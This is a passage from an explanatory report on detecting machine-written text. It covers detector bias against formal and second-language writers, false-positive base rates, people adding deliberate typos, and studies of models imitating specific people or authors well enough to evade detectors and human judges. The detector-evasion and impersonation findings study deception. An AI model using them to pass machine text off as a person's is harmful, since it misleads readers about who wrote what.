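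Two experiments changed typicality directly. One used *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. At a temperature of 2, two options with probabilities of 80% and 20% become 67% and 33%. As the temperature rose, the detector's average score for machine text fell from 0.92 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means certainly AI. Of 100 machine texts that the detector had caught, 86 now passed as human. In the other experiment, Smirnov varied formality and typicality separately and found that formality mattered less.

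In the other experiment, Smirnov corrected the grammar of essays by second-language writers without changing their content. The essays' scores rose by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the increase for fluent native writers after the same corrections. Correcting *New York Times* articles, which had few mistakes, made almost no difference. Fixing mistakes alone can therefore make a person's writing score as more machine-like on this detector.

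Typicality may not be the right name for what the detector uses. When Smirnov matched human and machine texts for perplexity under a separate model, the detector still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, down from 85%. That figure fell to 58% only when Smirnov matched the texts on a scale taken from inside the detector. That scale is close to the one that best separates machine from human text, so matching on it may remove other differences too.

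Whatever its cause, the bias against formal writing was large. The detector's median score for formal essays by native English speakers was 0.995, while machine text at a high temperature scored about 0.105. That is an extreme comparison, since people who use chatbots rarely change the temperature. How many formal human texts the detector flagged depended heavily on the threshold:

| How Smirnov set the threshold | Formal human texts flagged |
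|---|---:|
| Left at the detector's default | 70% |
| To flag 1% of informal human texts | 40% |
| To catch 90% of text from familiar generators | 5.5% |
| To catch 90% of text from new generators | 69% |

Smirnov accepts that a better threshold solves much of the problem for familiar generators. The claimed trade-off applies to generators the detector hasn't seen. Their texts score lower, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag many human writers. None of the retraining methods Smirnov tried removed the bias without making the detector worse at recognising new generators or shifting the false flags to another group.

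Smirnov also compared 56 public detectors and found none that was both fair to formal writers and good at recognising text from new generators. That result depends on the chosen cutoff, since the closest detector scored 0.4955 for fairness, just below the required 0.5.

Normalised scores are fairer to formal writers but miss a lot of current machine text. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) used text from mathematical papers and set thresholds so that each detector would flag only 0.1% of human passages. At that setting, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught about 1% or less of the passages by leading models.

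Polish doesn't always make classifiers more suspicious, though. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, studied 135,389 manuscripts by second-language writers, each in its original form and after a professional had edited it. These are the shares of manuscripts from before ChatGPT that five of their 13 detectors flagged:

| Detector | Original | Edited |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
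| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RADAR, a classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE, a classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The 99.8% figure means little, because Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied the same threshold of 0.5 to all of them. The direction of change is more informative. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate and more than halved MAGE's. Fast-DetectGPT's 25% rate also shows that a detector can normalise its scores and still produce many false flags.

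### How accurate are the best detectors now?

Smirnov's results come mostly from small public detectors, and current tests of the best commercial ones give very different results. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Pangram 4.1 on student essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and academic writing. It flagged none of the 9,687 English documents written by people and caught 97% of the documents written entirely by a model. Finding no errors in a sample of that size is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.03%.

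One of the researchers works for Pangram, but studies by other teams also found very low error rates. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should have contained almost no machine text. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources* (2026), though a sample that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1%. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy on AI text, and GPTZero claims an average accuracy of 99.76%.

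The human documents in Desai and colleagues' test included the kinds of formal writing that Smirnov's detectors flagged. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Smirnov found that the only way to avoid these false flags was to train or recalibrate a detector on formal human writing from every group it will judge. Smirnov considers this a heavy burden, but a company that sells a detector can afford to collect a great many examples.

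General-purpose chatbots now do as well, which is harder to explain. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon received only a prompt and one document at a time, yet it wrongly flagged just one of the same 9,687 human documents and caught 97% of the machine ones. The bias looks more like a property of small detectors with limited training than a structural property of detection, which is what Smirnov calls it. Smirnov tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

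The best detectors' remaining errors are mostly failures to flag machine text. In Huang and colleagues' test, Pangram 4 labelled only 32% to 36% of leading models' mathematical proofs as AI. A detector they trained on proofs caught 92%, so the proofs did contain usable cues. Pangram 4 also missed about 29% of machine texts in languages other than English, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

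GPTZero and an older version of Pangram disagreed about 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Pangram labeled 108 of those articles as AI, while GPTZero labeled them as human. Nobody knows who wrote them, but Pangram's record on human text suggests that GPTZero failed to detect AI writing in many of them.

### How many flags are right?

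Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations if few people cheat. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 50 of which are machine-written, and its detector catches 90% of those 50. It correctly flags 45 essays, and the number of false accusations depends on how many of the 950 human essays it also flags.

| False-positive rate | Human essays flagged | Flags that are right |
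|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.03% | 0.3 | 99% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 83% |
| 5.5% | 52 | 46% |
| 40% | 380 | 11% |

The last two false-positive rates, 5.5% and 40%, are Smirnov's for formal essays at two thresholds. At the threshold that gave 5.5%, his detector caught 90% of the text from familiar generators. The looser threshold that gave 40% would catch more machine essays, but even if it caught all 50, only 12% of the flags would be correct. If a detector catches 90% of machine essays, it is 90 times as likely to flag a machine essay as a human one when the false-positive rate is 1%, but only 2.25 times as likely when the rate is 40%. These multiples are the likelihood ratios of a flag.

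A flag is more likely to be right where machine writing is common. If half of the essays were machine-written, 69% of the flags would be right even at a false-positive rate of 40%. That proportion is plausible. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of the applicants, although the programme prohibited AI.

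The risk of a false accusation also grows with repeated checks. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays and its errors are independent, a student who hands in 20 essays has an 18% chance of being falsely accused at least once. Isley and colleagues measured this risk for applicants who each submitted about five essays. Among those who applied before ChatGPT's release, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. These figures include only the clearest verdicts. When the researchers added "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts, GPTZero's false-positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.

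### Second-language writers

In the best-known study showing that detectors can be unfair, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven of them on 91 essays written by Chinese students for TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays, compared with 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity.

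*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT improve the TOEFL essays' vocabulary. This greatly reduced the false flags, even though ChatGPT had now edited the essays. Simplifying the American essays' vocabulary increased the false flags.

These results seem to contradict Smirnov's. His detector flagged hardly any second-language essays at a strict threshold, and correcting their grammar made them look more machine-written. Al Ali and colleagues explain that both can be true because a small vocabulary makes writing more predictable while mistakes make it less predictable, and either effect can be larger. Average surprisal was 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones, so vocabulary seems to have mattered more there. In Czech, which has many word endings to get wrong, it was 3.48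 for learners and 3.19 for native schoolchildren.

The bias has shrunk since 2023, but some detectors still have it. Plagramme, a commercial detector that Al Ali and colleagues tested, flagged 23.1% of the same TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores hardly varied with perplexity, so something else must have caused the difference. In Czech, it flagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the native schoolchildren's, a difference that could be due to chance.

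Detectors may be more likely to wrongly flag short texts. Turnitin reported that its detector treated second-language writers differently only in texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That study also mentions anecdotes about people and detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI.

Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero's false-positive rate was higher for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. This is the most reassuring evidence, because they tested real application essays of 250 to 500 words each.

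People who write a text themselves and then have a chatbot polish it also risk being flagged. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) had models lightly revise 400 Arabic articles written by people, aiming to change 10% of each. The commercial detector Originality.AI flagged 8% of the human articles in their first test, but 88% of the articles revised by Mistral or Gemma 3.

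Whether it is wrong to flag text that a person wrote and a model changed depends on the rule the writer is supposed to follow. Detectors also treat such text differently. GPTZero's "AI written" label covers human writing that a model has rewritten, while Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a threshold.

### Detectors that give reasons

A score gives an accused writer no reasons to dispute, so some researchers have built detectors that explain their verdicts in words. Su and colleagues' detector, described in the first section, lists smooth and unvarying prose among its signs of machine authorship. *Reasoning-Aware AIGC Detection via Alignment and Reinforcement* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents another, which averaged 91% accuracy on five tests, compared with 80% for Binoculars and 73% for Fast-DetectGPT.

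Their detector learned to explain its answers from examples written by OpenAI's o3. The researchers had given o3 the right answer for each text and asked it to reconstruct the reasoning, so the cues the detector mentions may not be valid, as with Su and colleagues' detector.

The chatbots in Desai and colleagues' study also explained their verdicts. Chatbots have quickly become better at identifying whether a person or a machine wrote a text. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, was 55% accurate, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate. Laubrock's poor results with slightly older models came from short chat messages, whereas the documents in Desai and colleagues' full collection averaged 751 words.

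Several of the chatbots' cues are forms of idealized quality. The chatbots cited hedged claims as a sign of machine prose, although GPT-4 had hedged less than the students in Jiang and Hyland's comparison. Hedging may be a better sign of newer models' writing. When the chatbots tried to identify which company's model had written a text, they associated hedging with OpenAI's models and fair treatment of opposing views with Anthropic's. Three of the five chatbots named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

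The reasons a chatbot gives may not be the ones that decide its verdict. In 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for entirely human texts, a date in the text was given as evidence that it was older than language models. Desai and colleagues then changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. At most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt.

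## Does a mistake still show that a person wrote the text?

Typing mistakes can be good evidence that a person wrote a text, but they become weaker evidence as more people ask chatbots to make them. Some people now make mistakes on purpose because readers keep accusing them of using AI.

### Accusations against good writers

Jenny Campbell is deaf and has relied on writing since childhood. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes how she answered a question about mental health on Reddit in about three careful paragraphs, with encouragement at the start and the end. Another user replied that AI had written her answer. Her profile showed about a dozen such disputes over five months. She has since stopped using em dashes and started inserting mistakes, which she finds "painful".

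Campbell thinks people accuse her of using AI because she writes well. Her accusers seldom gave reasons, so they may have reacted to a specific feature of her writing, such as the reassuring formula she learned for helping people, which chatbots also use.

Other writers learned the suspicious habits at school. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, Olang describes spending days on a proposal, then being asked to rewrite it with "a more human touch". Olang blames Kenya's primary school leaving exam, which gave pupils forty minutes to write a composition. Teachers told them to open with a proverb, show off their vocabulary and return to the proverb at the end. Olang argues that ChatGPT sounds like people with this schooling because it learned from formal English too. That is probably only part of the reason, since base models learn from the same text and mostly don't sound like assistants.

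Stabiner (2026), in *You can blame me for all those em dashes in AI-generated text*, fears that her style "now invites suspicion". The 63,000-word book she has just finished has a great many em dashes, like the others she has written over more than 40 years. Moser, in *How AI fluency is forcing human writers to prove their authenticity*, quotes a woman who was told that her work was good but read like AI.

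Good prose used to take skill or time, so readers could treat it as a sign of either. In slhck.info's *Academic Reviewing Is Not Fun Anymore* (2026), a reviewer complains of losing that sign. The reviewer could once reject an incomprehensible manuscript without studying its method. Now every manuscript reads plausibly, and judging the research takes longer.

These accounts show that such suspicions occur, but not how often the suspicions are wrong. People who are wrongly accused have a reason to write about it, and people who did use a chatbot have a reason to deny it. WHYY, for example, mentions disciplinary action against students, but for both real and suspected AI use.

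Some cases may never be settled. After readers questioned a winning story from the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, the magazine Granta asked Claude about it. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Claude concluded the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said that perhaps "we never will know".

### Why do Amazon reviewers suspect a book?

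Readers also accuse books they think are bad of being written by AI. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and had GPT-5.2 score how strongly each alleged that AI wrote the book. It flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), two of which made no such claim. It flagged 13 of the 37 reviews (35%) of books about generative AI, but fewer than 6% of reviews in the other seven categories, which included gardening and American history.

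| Main reason for suspecting AI | Reviews |
|---|---:|
| Style, such as em dashes or three-part sentences | 8 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| No reason given | 7 |
| Poor grammar, editing or coherence | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd images | 4 |
| An author who may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Nobody's main reason for suspecting that a machine wrote a book was that it was too good. But Dibia didn't look for accusations in reviews of more than three stars, and readers who admired a book despite their suspicion would probably have rated it that highly.

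Four book reviewers treated bad writing as a sign of machine authorship, while Russell and colleagues' expert readers expected machines to make hardly any mistakes. Dibia points out that older or cheaper models may have produced some of these books. One reviewer of a security guide couldn't decide whether the cause was "AI slop", poor editing or an author whose first language wasn't English.

Readers' suspicions don't prove that a machine wrote a book. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. A book's subject also seems to affect whether readers blame AI for its faults. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI or machine learning also alleged AI authorship, compared with 4.4% of those for books on non-technical subjects. Reading about AI may make people more likely to suspect it, though books about AI may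 also contain more machine text. Dibia could not find out who wrote any of the books.

Eight books each drew accusations from several reviewers. For four of them, reviewers also cited something concrete, such as AI-generated images or an author they couldn't trace. Such details are better evidence than a complaint about style, but a machine-made picture in a colouring book shows only where the picture came from.

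### People and chatbot users add the same mistakes

To Vima's *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn’t Use AI*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report by Te-Ping Chen, describes people who try to make their writing look human, whether or not they use AI. Sarah Suzuki Harvard, a copywriter in Brooklyn who fears an accusation, adds phrases such as "hey yo, for real" to her posts. Garrett Marcy, who uses AI to help him write, takes out the em dashes and sometimes leaves in an accidental typo. Sean Chou, who founded an AI company, has AI draft his LinkedIn posts and replaces each em dash with two short dashes to make them look handmade.

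In Emma Madden's article for WIRED (2026), the novelist Laura Brooke Robson says she has an urge to make little mistakes, "like winks to the reader". The article also describes Sinceerly, an app that leaves typos in emails and adds "sent from my iPhone". The investor Tunguz (2026) puts unusual punctuation into his blog posts as a sign of sincerity and then has AI edit them.

Some of these mistakes are unconvincing. Andy O'Bryan, who co-founded a group for entrepreneurs interested in AI, told Chen that he finds a single error in the middle of an otherwise perfect paragraph. Turing foresaw such badly chosen mistakes.

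### How much is a typo worth?

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of emails written by people contain a typo and only 2% of those written by machines do. A typo is then 30 times as probable in a person's email as in a machine's, so finding one multiplies the odds that a person wrote the email by 30.

Now suppose that chatbot users have a typo added to a third of the machine emails, and 2% of the rest still contain one. The share of machine emails with a typo rises to 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.02, or about 34.7%, and the ratio falls to 60/34.7, or about 1.7.

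| Machine emails given a typo on purpose | All machine emails with a typo | What a typo favours |
|---:|---:|---|
| None | 2% | A person, 30 to 1 |
| 10% | 11.8% | A person, 5.1 to 1 |
| One third | 34.7% | A person, 1.7 to 1 |
| 59% | 60% | Neither |
| All | 100% | A machine, 1.7 to 1 |

Typos lose most of their value as evidence of human authorship even when only a small share of chatbot users fake them. If one user in ten does, the evidence is already about six times weaker.

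When people add mistakes to their own writing, text without mistakes becomes stronger evidence of a machine. In the one-third case, 65.3% of machine emails and 40% of human ones have no typos, so an email with no typos favours a machine by about 1.6 to 1. If people add errors until 80% of their emails contain one, only 20% have none, and the ratio doubles to about 3.3 to 1. Campbell's mistakes may protect her, but they make careful spellers look slightly more like chatbots.

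In economics, a signal is informative if it is harder to fake than to give honestly. Typos are a poor signal of human authorship because a chatbot user can fake them more easily than a careful writer can bear to make them. Hollandbeck (2026), in *Contrariwise*, points out that the user need only add an instruction such as "misspell one out of every 2000 words". Hollandbeck, who edits the Saturday Evening Post, finds it painful to discover a real mistake in print. Deliberate typos are therefore most uncomfortable for the good writers who need protection from suspicion. Hollandbeck adds that fraudsters have long put small errors in phishing emails to make them look authentic.

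### Does a mistake look human or careless?

The meaning of a misprint has changed before. *The Typo Vibe Shift*, an article in The Atlantic, reports that lists of errors once made a printed book seem more credible because they showed that somebody had checked it. Typewriters later made a typo look like laziness, since writers could have reread their own pages.

That second attitude lasted into the internet age. *Does typo prove you're human* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Nicole Ellison, who studies communication at the University of Michigan, once found that people on dating sites took typos as a sign that someone was uneducated or didn't care. Ellison now thinks a typo may instead suggest that the sender took the time to write the message.

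In experiments with machine text, Jakesch and colleagues' readers took bad grammar as a sign of a machine, while Garcia and colleagues' more recent participants took typos as a sign of a person. Perhaps readers have learned that chatbots can spell. But the two studies used different kinds of text, and in the 2020s some of Dibia's reviewers still took bad grammar as a sign of a machine.

Ben Horwitz, who built Sinceerly, tested it in emails to the heads of Fortune 500 companies. WIRED reports that they opened only the emails with misspelled, lowercase subject lines. The article gives no numbers, and they may have opened those emails because the odd subject lines stood out, not because they believed a person wrote them.

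### Writing under the threat of a detector

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether people write differently with a chatbot if they expect a detector to check the result. Twenty-one people, recruited largely through Tabach's contacts, wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with Claude available to help. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text, and nine didn't. The notice included no threat of a penalty and no hint about what the tool would look for.

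Then 251 judges made 1,999 comparisons, each between a warned writer's text and an unwarned writer's text on the same side of the question. They had to say which text was "written by a human", and didn't know that both writers had a chatbot. They chose the warned writer's text 54.13% of the time.

The 1,999 judgments were not independent because the judges read the same 41 texts, so the experiment in effect compares 12 writers with nine. If the judgments had been independent, chance would produce a result this far from 50% about once in 4,000 experiments. More judges would have measured the appeal of those texts more precisely, but would have added little evidence about how a warning affects writers in general.

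One writer in the warned group had a large effect on the result. This person wrote both pieces alone, without ever messaging the chatbot, and judges chose those two texts 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the overall figure falls from 54.13% to about 52.1%. Judges chose some of the other texts less than a third of the time and others more than two-thirds, so a gap that small could easily come from who happened to be in each group.

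The judges were also right about this writer. The result therefore includes both people who may have disguised a chatbot's text and people who stopped using the chatbot. Most writers in both groups pasted the chatbot's answers almost unchanged. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the median text scored 0.98 in the unwarned group and 0.95 in the warned group.

Tabach found no clear difference between the groups in sentence length, contractions or other features of style, and concluded that judges noticed something these measures don't capture. But the study had so few writers that it could have missed a real difference. It also didn't measure spelling mistakes, so it can't show whether the warning made anyone leave errors in.

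### Signs that are harder to fake

Personal detail is harder to fake than a typo, but only if someone can check it. Philip Picardi, the editor of Playboy, told WIRED that he received about 1,000 pitches after inviting submissions in May 2026 and thought AI had generated most of them. He now looks for first-person experience. A chatbot can easily invent a grandmother, but a conversation with a named colleague is much harder to fake because an editor can ask the colleague about it.

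Even a confirmed detail shows only that someone had the experience, because a person can give a chatbot true memories and have it write the text.

A record of drafts is better evidence of who wrote a text than a mistake is. Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers. Now human writers are on trial* describes a manuscript by Falade that reportedly attracted an offer of more than $2 million. The agents withdrew the manuscript because they could no longer verify how it had developed "from origin to completion". Falade denies using AI to write the book and says racial bias shaped the response.

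Drafts can also show when machine-generated text was added to a manuscript. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after readers alleged that she had relied heavily on AI. Ballard rejects the allegation and says that an editor she hired ran the book through AI software. Testing that explanation would require dated copies from before and after the edit, not just the finished book.

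Tabach's experiment had such a record, because the website logged every message to the chatbot. The log showed which writer never used the chatbot, but about a quarter of the judgments on that writer's texts were wrong. A log like this isn't conclusive either, since a writer could have a second chatbot open in another window. Someone could also fake drafts, but inventing plausible false starts and revisions with believable dates is far more work than misspelling a word.

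The absence of drafts is much weaker evidence. Suppose half of the people who wrote their own books could produce convincing drafts, and 5% of those who had a chatbot write theirs could fake them. Having drafts would then favour a human author by 10 to 1, but having none would favour a chatbot by only 1.9 to 1, because plenty of honest writers delete old versions. Keeping drafts wouldn't help Campbell much either, since nobody is likely to ask for the drafts of a Reddit comment.

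## Can models learn human imperfection, and what would that mean for deception?

Models learn some human imperfections much more easily than others. A model can add typos after a single instruction, but it needs examples of a particular person's writing to match how that person writes. Gaps in a person's knowledge and misunderstandings are harder to reproduce, because the model has to be wrong about some things, right about others, and consistent about both.

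### Mistakes that people really make

Suppose a pupil believes that (a + b)² equals a² + b². She will say that (2 + 3)² is 13 and (1 + 4)² is 17, when both are 25, but she may still solve 3x = 12 correctly. A program that gave random wrong answers could get the same mark on a test, but a teacher reading its answers would find no misunderstanding that explained them.

In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024), Sonkar and colleagues trained language models on algebra solutions that contained such misconceptions. The models learned the errors easily but got worse at problems that the misconceptions shouldn't affect. Adding correct solutions to the training data fixed this, and in some cases one correct solution for every four wrong ones was enough.

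Chess programs can learn human mistakes too. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a program called Maia on millions of online games to predict the move a person would make, which often isn't the best one (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020). Each version learned from players of similar strength and was best at predicting players near that level. Maia matched the person's move about half the time, more often than ordinary chess engines did, even weakened ones.

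Kabbach thought someone would have to find out which mistakes are normal before a machine could make them. This is fairly easy in chess and algebra, because there are plenty of recorded errors and a program can check each answer. Nobody has a comparable record of what a typical 30-year-old nurse doesn't know about Shakespeare, so a model can only imitate those gaps by guesswork.

### Replies on social media

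In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. Most were small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. The researchers then trained a classifier on a mix of model and human replies and tested it on replies it hadn't seen.

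When the models were given only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. After the researchers tried several ways to make the replies more human, it was still right 70% to 80% of the time. Showing the models some of the user's earlier posts helped. Describing the user's interests and manner made almost no difference, although persona prompts greatly helped models fool people in Turing tests. A classifier can use any regular difference it finds, unlike a judge who relies on informal wording.

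Toxicity was among the most useful clues for nearly all the models, and emotional tone still set them apart. On X and Reddit, toxicity became relatively more important after the improvements. A clue can gain importance because other differences disappear, so this doesn't show that the gap in toxicity grew. But it fits Chakraborty and colleagues' finding that personas barely made GPT-5.2's comments more toxic.

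Pagan and colleagues also found a trade-off between sounding human and keeping the meaning. Each model wrote 20 replies to every post. The researchers compared picking the reply that a program rated most human with picking the reply closest in meaning to the real user's. The table shows how similar the picked replies were to the user's own, on a scale where 1 would be a near-perfect match.

| Platform | Description of the user only | Chosen to sound human | Chosen to match the real reply |
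|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Pagan and colleagues describe the two aims as competing, but their data suggest that the two have little to do with each other, so choosing replies for one doesn't help with the other. The two methods picked the same reply about 5% to 10% of the time, and chance alone would give 5%. If the most human replies tended to be the furthest in meaning, the methods should have agreed less often than chance.

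This score is also only a loose measure of meaning. Two people can answer the same post in very different ways, so a reply that scores 0.19 may still be sensible. The study didn't measure how similar two human replies would be.

### Fiction in an author's style

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, found that training could make machine-written literary text almost undetectable. In a contest much like Chakrabarty and Dhillon's, trained writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Writers and models got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of each author's style. For 30 living authors, the researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

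The expert writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. The first four rows show how often they chose the machine excerpt. The figures for prompted models in those rows are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Measure | Prompted models | Models trained on the author's books |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts thought it closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
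| Experts thought it better written | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers thought it closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Other readers thought it better written | 57% | 70% |
| Pangram flagged it as AI | 97% | 3% |

GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the others. Neither detector flagged a human excerpt. But there were only 30 excerpts by the specially trained models, so Pangram's 3% presumably means it flagged one, and its true detection rate could be as high as 17%.

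The training evidently removed some of the models' habits, including their frequent use of clichés. Experts had tended to like excerpts less when Pangram rated them as more machine-like, and clichés explained about 16% of this link for the prompted models. After training, clichés explained almost none of it. The models learned an author's particular way of writing, which is different from learning to make mistakes. Even a very accomplished novelist's style is far from the chatbot's usual polish.

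### Why did training work so much better for fiction?

Chakrabarty and colleagues used a more capable model than Pagan and colleagues did, and trained each copy on a single author's books. Their costs imply that each author's books supplied roughly 1 to 11 million tokens. Pagan and colleagues trained their models on short replies by many users. More data doesn't seem to fully explain the different results, though, because imitations of authors with more text weren't noticeably more popular.

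Genre may also matter. People replying to political posts are often rude, and chatbots' training discourages rudeness, but a model can imitate most novelists without being rude.

The choice of detector probably matters most. Pagan and colleagues' classifier was trained on replies from the same models, so it could pick up any remaining cues. Pangram is a general detector and had presumably not been trained on text from these fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o. Its 3% detection rate shows that the excerpts were unlike the machine text it was trained on, but they may still have contained cues that another detector could learn. Researchers could check this by training a detector on excerpts imitating some of the authors and testing it on excerpts imitating the others.

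### Can a machine pass for someone's friend?

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested imitation of a particular person with the Personal Imitation Game. A player chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden partners about a topic such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. One partner is the player's friend, and the other is pretending to be that friend. When people filled all three roles, players identified their real friend in 17 of 30 games, which isn't clearly better than guessing.

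The study's lead author then built a system to imitate himself. It gave Gemini 1.5 Pro his personality test results, notes on his writing habits, a 2,400-word autobiography and relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that an AI was involved. In 7 of 10 games, they chose the machine over another friend who was imitating him, and in 13 of 20 games they chose the author himself over the machine.

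Neither result differs clearly from chance. The machine's long-run success rate against a friend could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, and the author's against the machine from 43% to 82%. He was also answering two chats at once in those games, which may have made him less convincing as himself.

The friends' comments are more informative. Several noticed that the machine overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, and one friend saw it open three messages with "Yo bruh", all formatted the same way. Another friend called it incompetent and got no reaction, which seemed suspicious because the real author "would've pushed back". The prompt included an instruction to stay on topic, which may have caused some of this meekness.

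The system was also poor at using what the author knew. One friend recognised him because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The system had access to the same exchange but didn't mention the city. It had learned the emojis, but learning when a shared memory would come up naturally is much harder.

Newer models may do better. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users from the text alone, so it must have learned a lot about how individuals write. But a model that can recognise someone's style may not be able to reproduce it.

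### Habits that newer models have lost

Developers can also remove a well-known sign of machine writing for all of a model's users at once, and the em dash is the clearest example. *The Last Fingerprint* compared twelve models told to avoid formatting such as headings and bullet points. Meta's Llama models used no em dashes, while GPT-4.1 used 9.1 per 1,000 words. Some models kept using em dashes even when explicitly told not to.

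In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would obey users who asked it to avoid em dashes, calling this a "small-but-happy win" (quoted in Lamba, *The Optionality Trap*). The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes an eighth as often as people do and that Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly uses them, but it gives no source for these figures.

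If they are right, an em dash now suggests a human author rather than one of those models. Suppose people use one em dash per 1,000 words on average and a model uses an eighth of that. If the dashes fall at random, about 63% of 1,000-word human texts contain at least one, compared with 12% of the model's, so an em dash would favour a human author by about 5 to 1. A reader who still treats it as a sign of a machine would be wrong about these models more often than someone who ignored punctuation.

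Em dashes are still becoming more common online. In a sample of 490,000 web pages, the Pew Research Center found that their rate nearly doubled between early 2023 and early 2026, from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Brewster (2026) found that their use in popular Substack essays has risen nearly sixfold since before ChatGPT. These increases may come from older models and from people who picked up the habit by reading their output, since models that avoid em dashes can't have caused them.

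### Passing off machine text as one's own

People can pass off a chatbot's messages as their own without disguising them, because recipients rarely suspect anything. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note to a friend or a job application. ChatGPT had written every email. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The table gives the average standardised ratings, where 0 is the average for everyone.

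| What participants learned about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

Participants who learned nothing about the email's source judged Alex just as favourably as those who believed Alex had written it. Its polish evidently didn't put them off. Some who learned that AI had written the email called Alex lazy and insincere.

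The "could be either" group gives an estimate of how suspicious people become once someone raises the possibility. Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader averages the two known impressions, weighted by how likely each source seems:

impression = (chance of human × 0.39) + (chance of AI × −0.94)

An impression of 0.13 implies that these readers put the chance of AI use at about 19%. Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, since 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But the 46% includes anyone who did so even once. On average, participants had used AI for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16%, so 19% may be a sensible guess for an ordinary email. The first group's apparent lack of suspicion is harder to defend.

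The researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and other kinds of message, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026) reports that the results followed the same pattern in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*. People who often sent AI-written messages themselves were no more suspicious than others. Both experiments used imaginary situations, though, so someone reading a real job application might be more careful.

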